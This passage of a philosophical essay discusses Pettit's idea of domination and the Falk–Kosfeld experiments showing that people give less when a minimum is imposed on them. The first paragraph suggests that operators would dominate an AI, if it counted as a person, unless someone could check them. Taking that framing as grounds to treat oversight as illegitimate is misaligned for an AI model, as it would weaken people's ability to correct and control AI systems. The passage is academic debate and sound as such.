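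These are good reasons to reject complete control as the standard, but the amount of control doesn't settle whether someone dominates. The jealous partner's control is limited too, and it is still objectionable. Pettit's account helps to explain the difference. An employer whose only power was to fire people for their political opinions would have very little control over them, but would still dominate them if nothing checked that power. Parents may decide far more about a small child's day, but courts and relatives can step in if they abuse their power. If an AI ever counted as a person, its operators would dominate it even with a modest list of commands unless somebody else could stop them.

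### What people give when someone restricts them

Control can also fail in practice because people may dislike it and do less. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* with a two-player game. One player, the agent, chose how much to do for the other, the principal, whose interests conflicted with the agent's. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the choice open. A purely selfish agent would do as little as possible, so the minimum should help the principal.

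Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum. When asked how they felt, most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. The overall effect on the principal's payoff didn't simply rise or fall as the minimum increased.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that seven out of ten agents would freely give 30 points and the other three would give nothing, for an average of 21. A minimum of 5 makes the selfish agents give 5, but if it offends the generous ones and they give only 15, the average falls to 12. A minimum of 25 raises the average to at least 25, because even an offended agent has to give that much. The principal does worst with a weak restriction, which offends the generous agents and gets little from the selfish ones.

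Falk and Kosfeld (2004) report in *Distrust*, an earlier version of the study, that most principals chose not to impose a minimum. On average, these principals got more from their agents than those who imposed one.

*Hidden Costs of Control* (2010) repeated the game three times with the low and medium minimums and 364 participants in total, and its results largely conflicted with the original ones. Agents still tended to react badly to control, but the effect was mostly small, and it led to relationships with little trust, perhaps because principals who lose little by imposing a minimum have little reason to risk leaving it out. Other experimenters have reproduced the original drop, and in one variation it disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. That fits the idea that people object to what a restriction implies about them, and perhaps also Kolodny's that they object to ranking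 below the person who imposes it.

The experiments measure how people react to a restriction, not whether they mind being under a power that nobody uses. Agents who faced no minimum could choose freely only because the principal had decided to let them. The stakes were far too small to involve a basic liberty, but the arrangement resembles Pettit's example of an employer who lets an employee speak at election time. In the original experiment, principals also earned more on average when they left the power unused. If that result holds outside the laboratory, it gives controllers a good reason not to use a power, but no reason to give it up.
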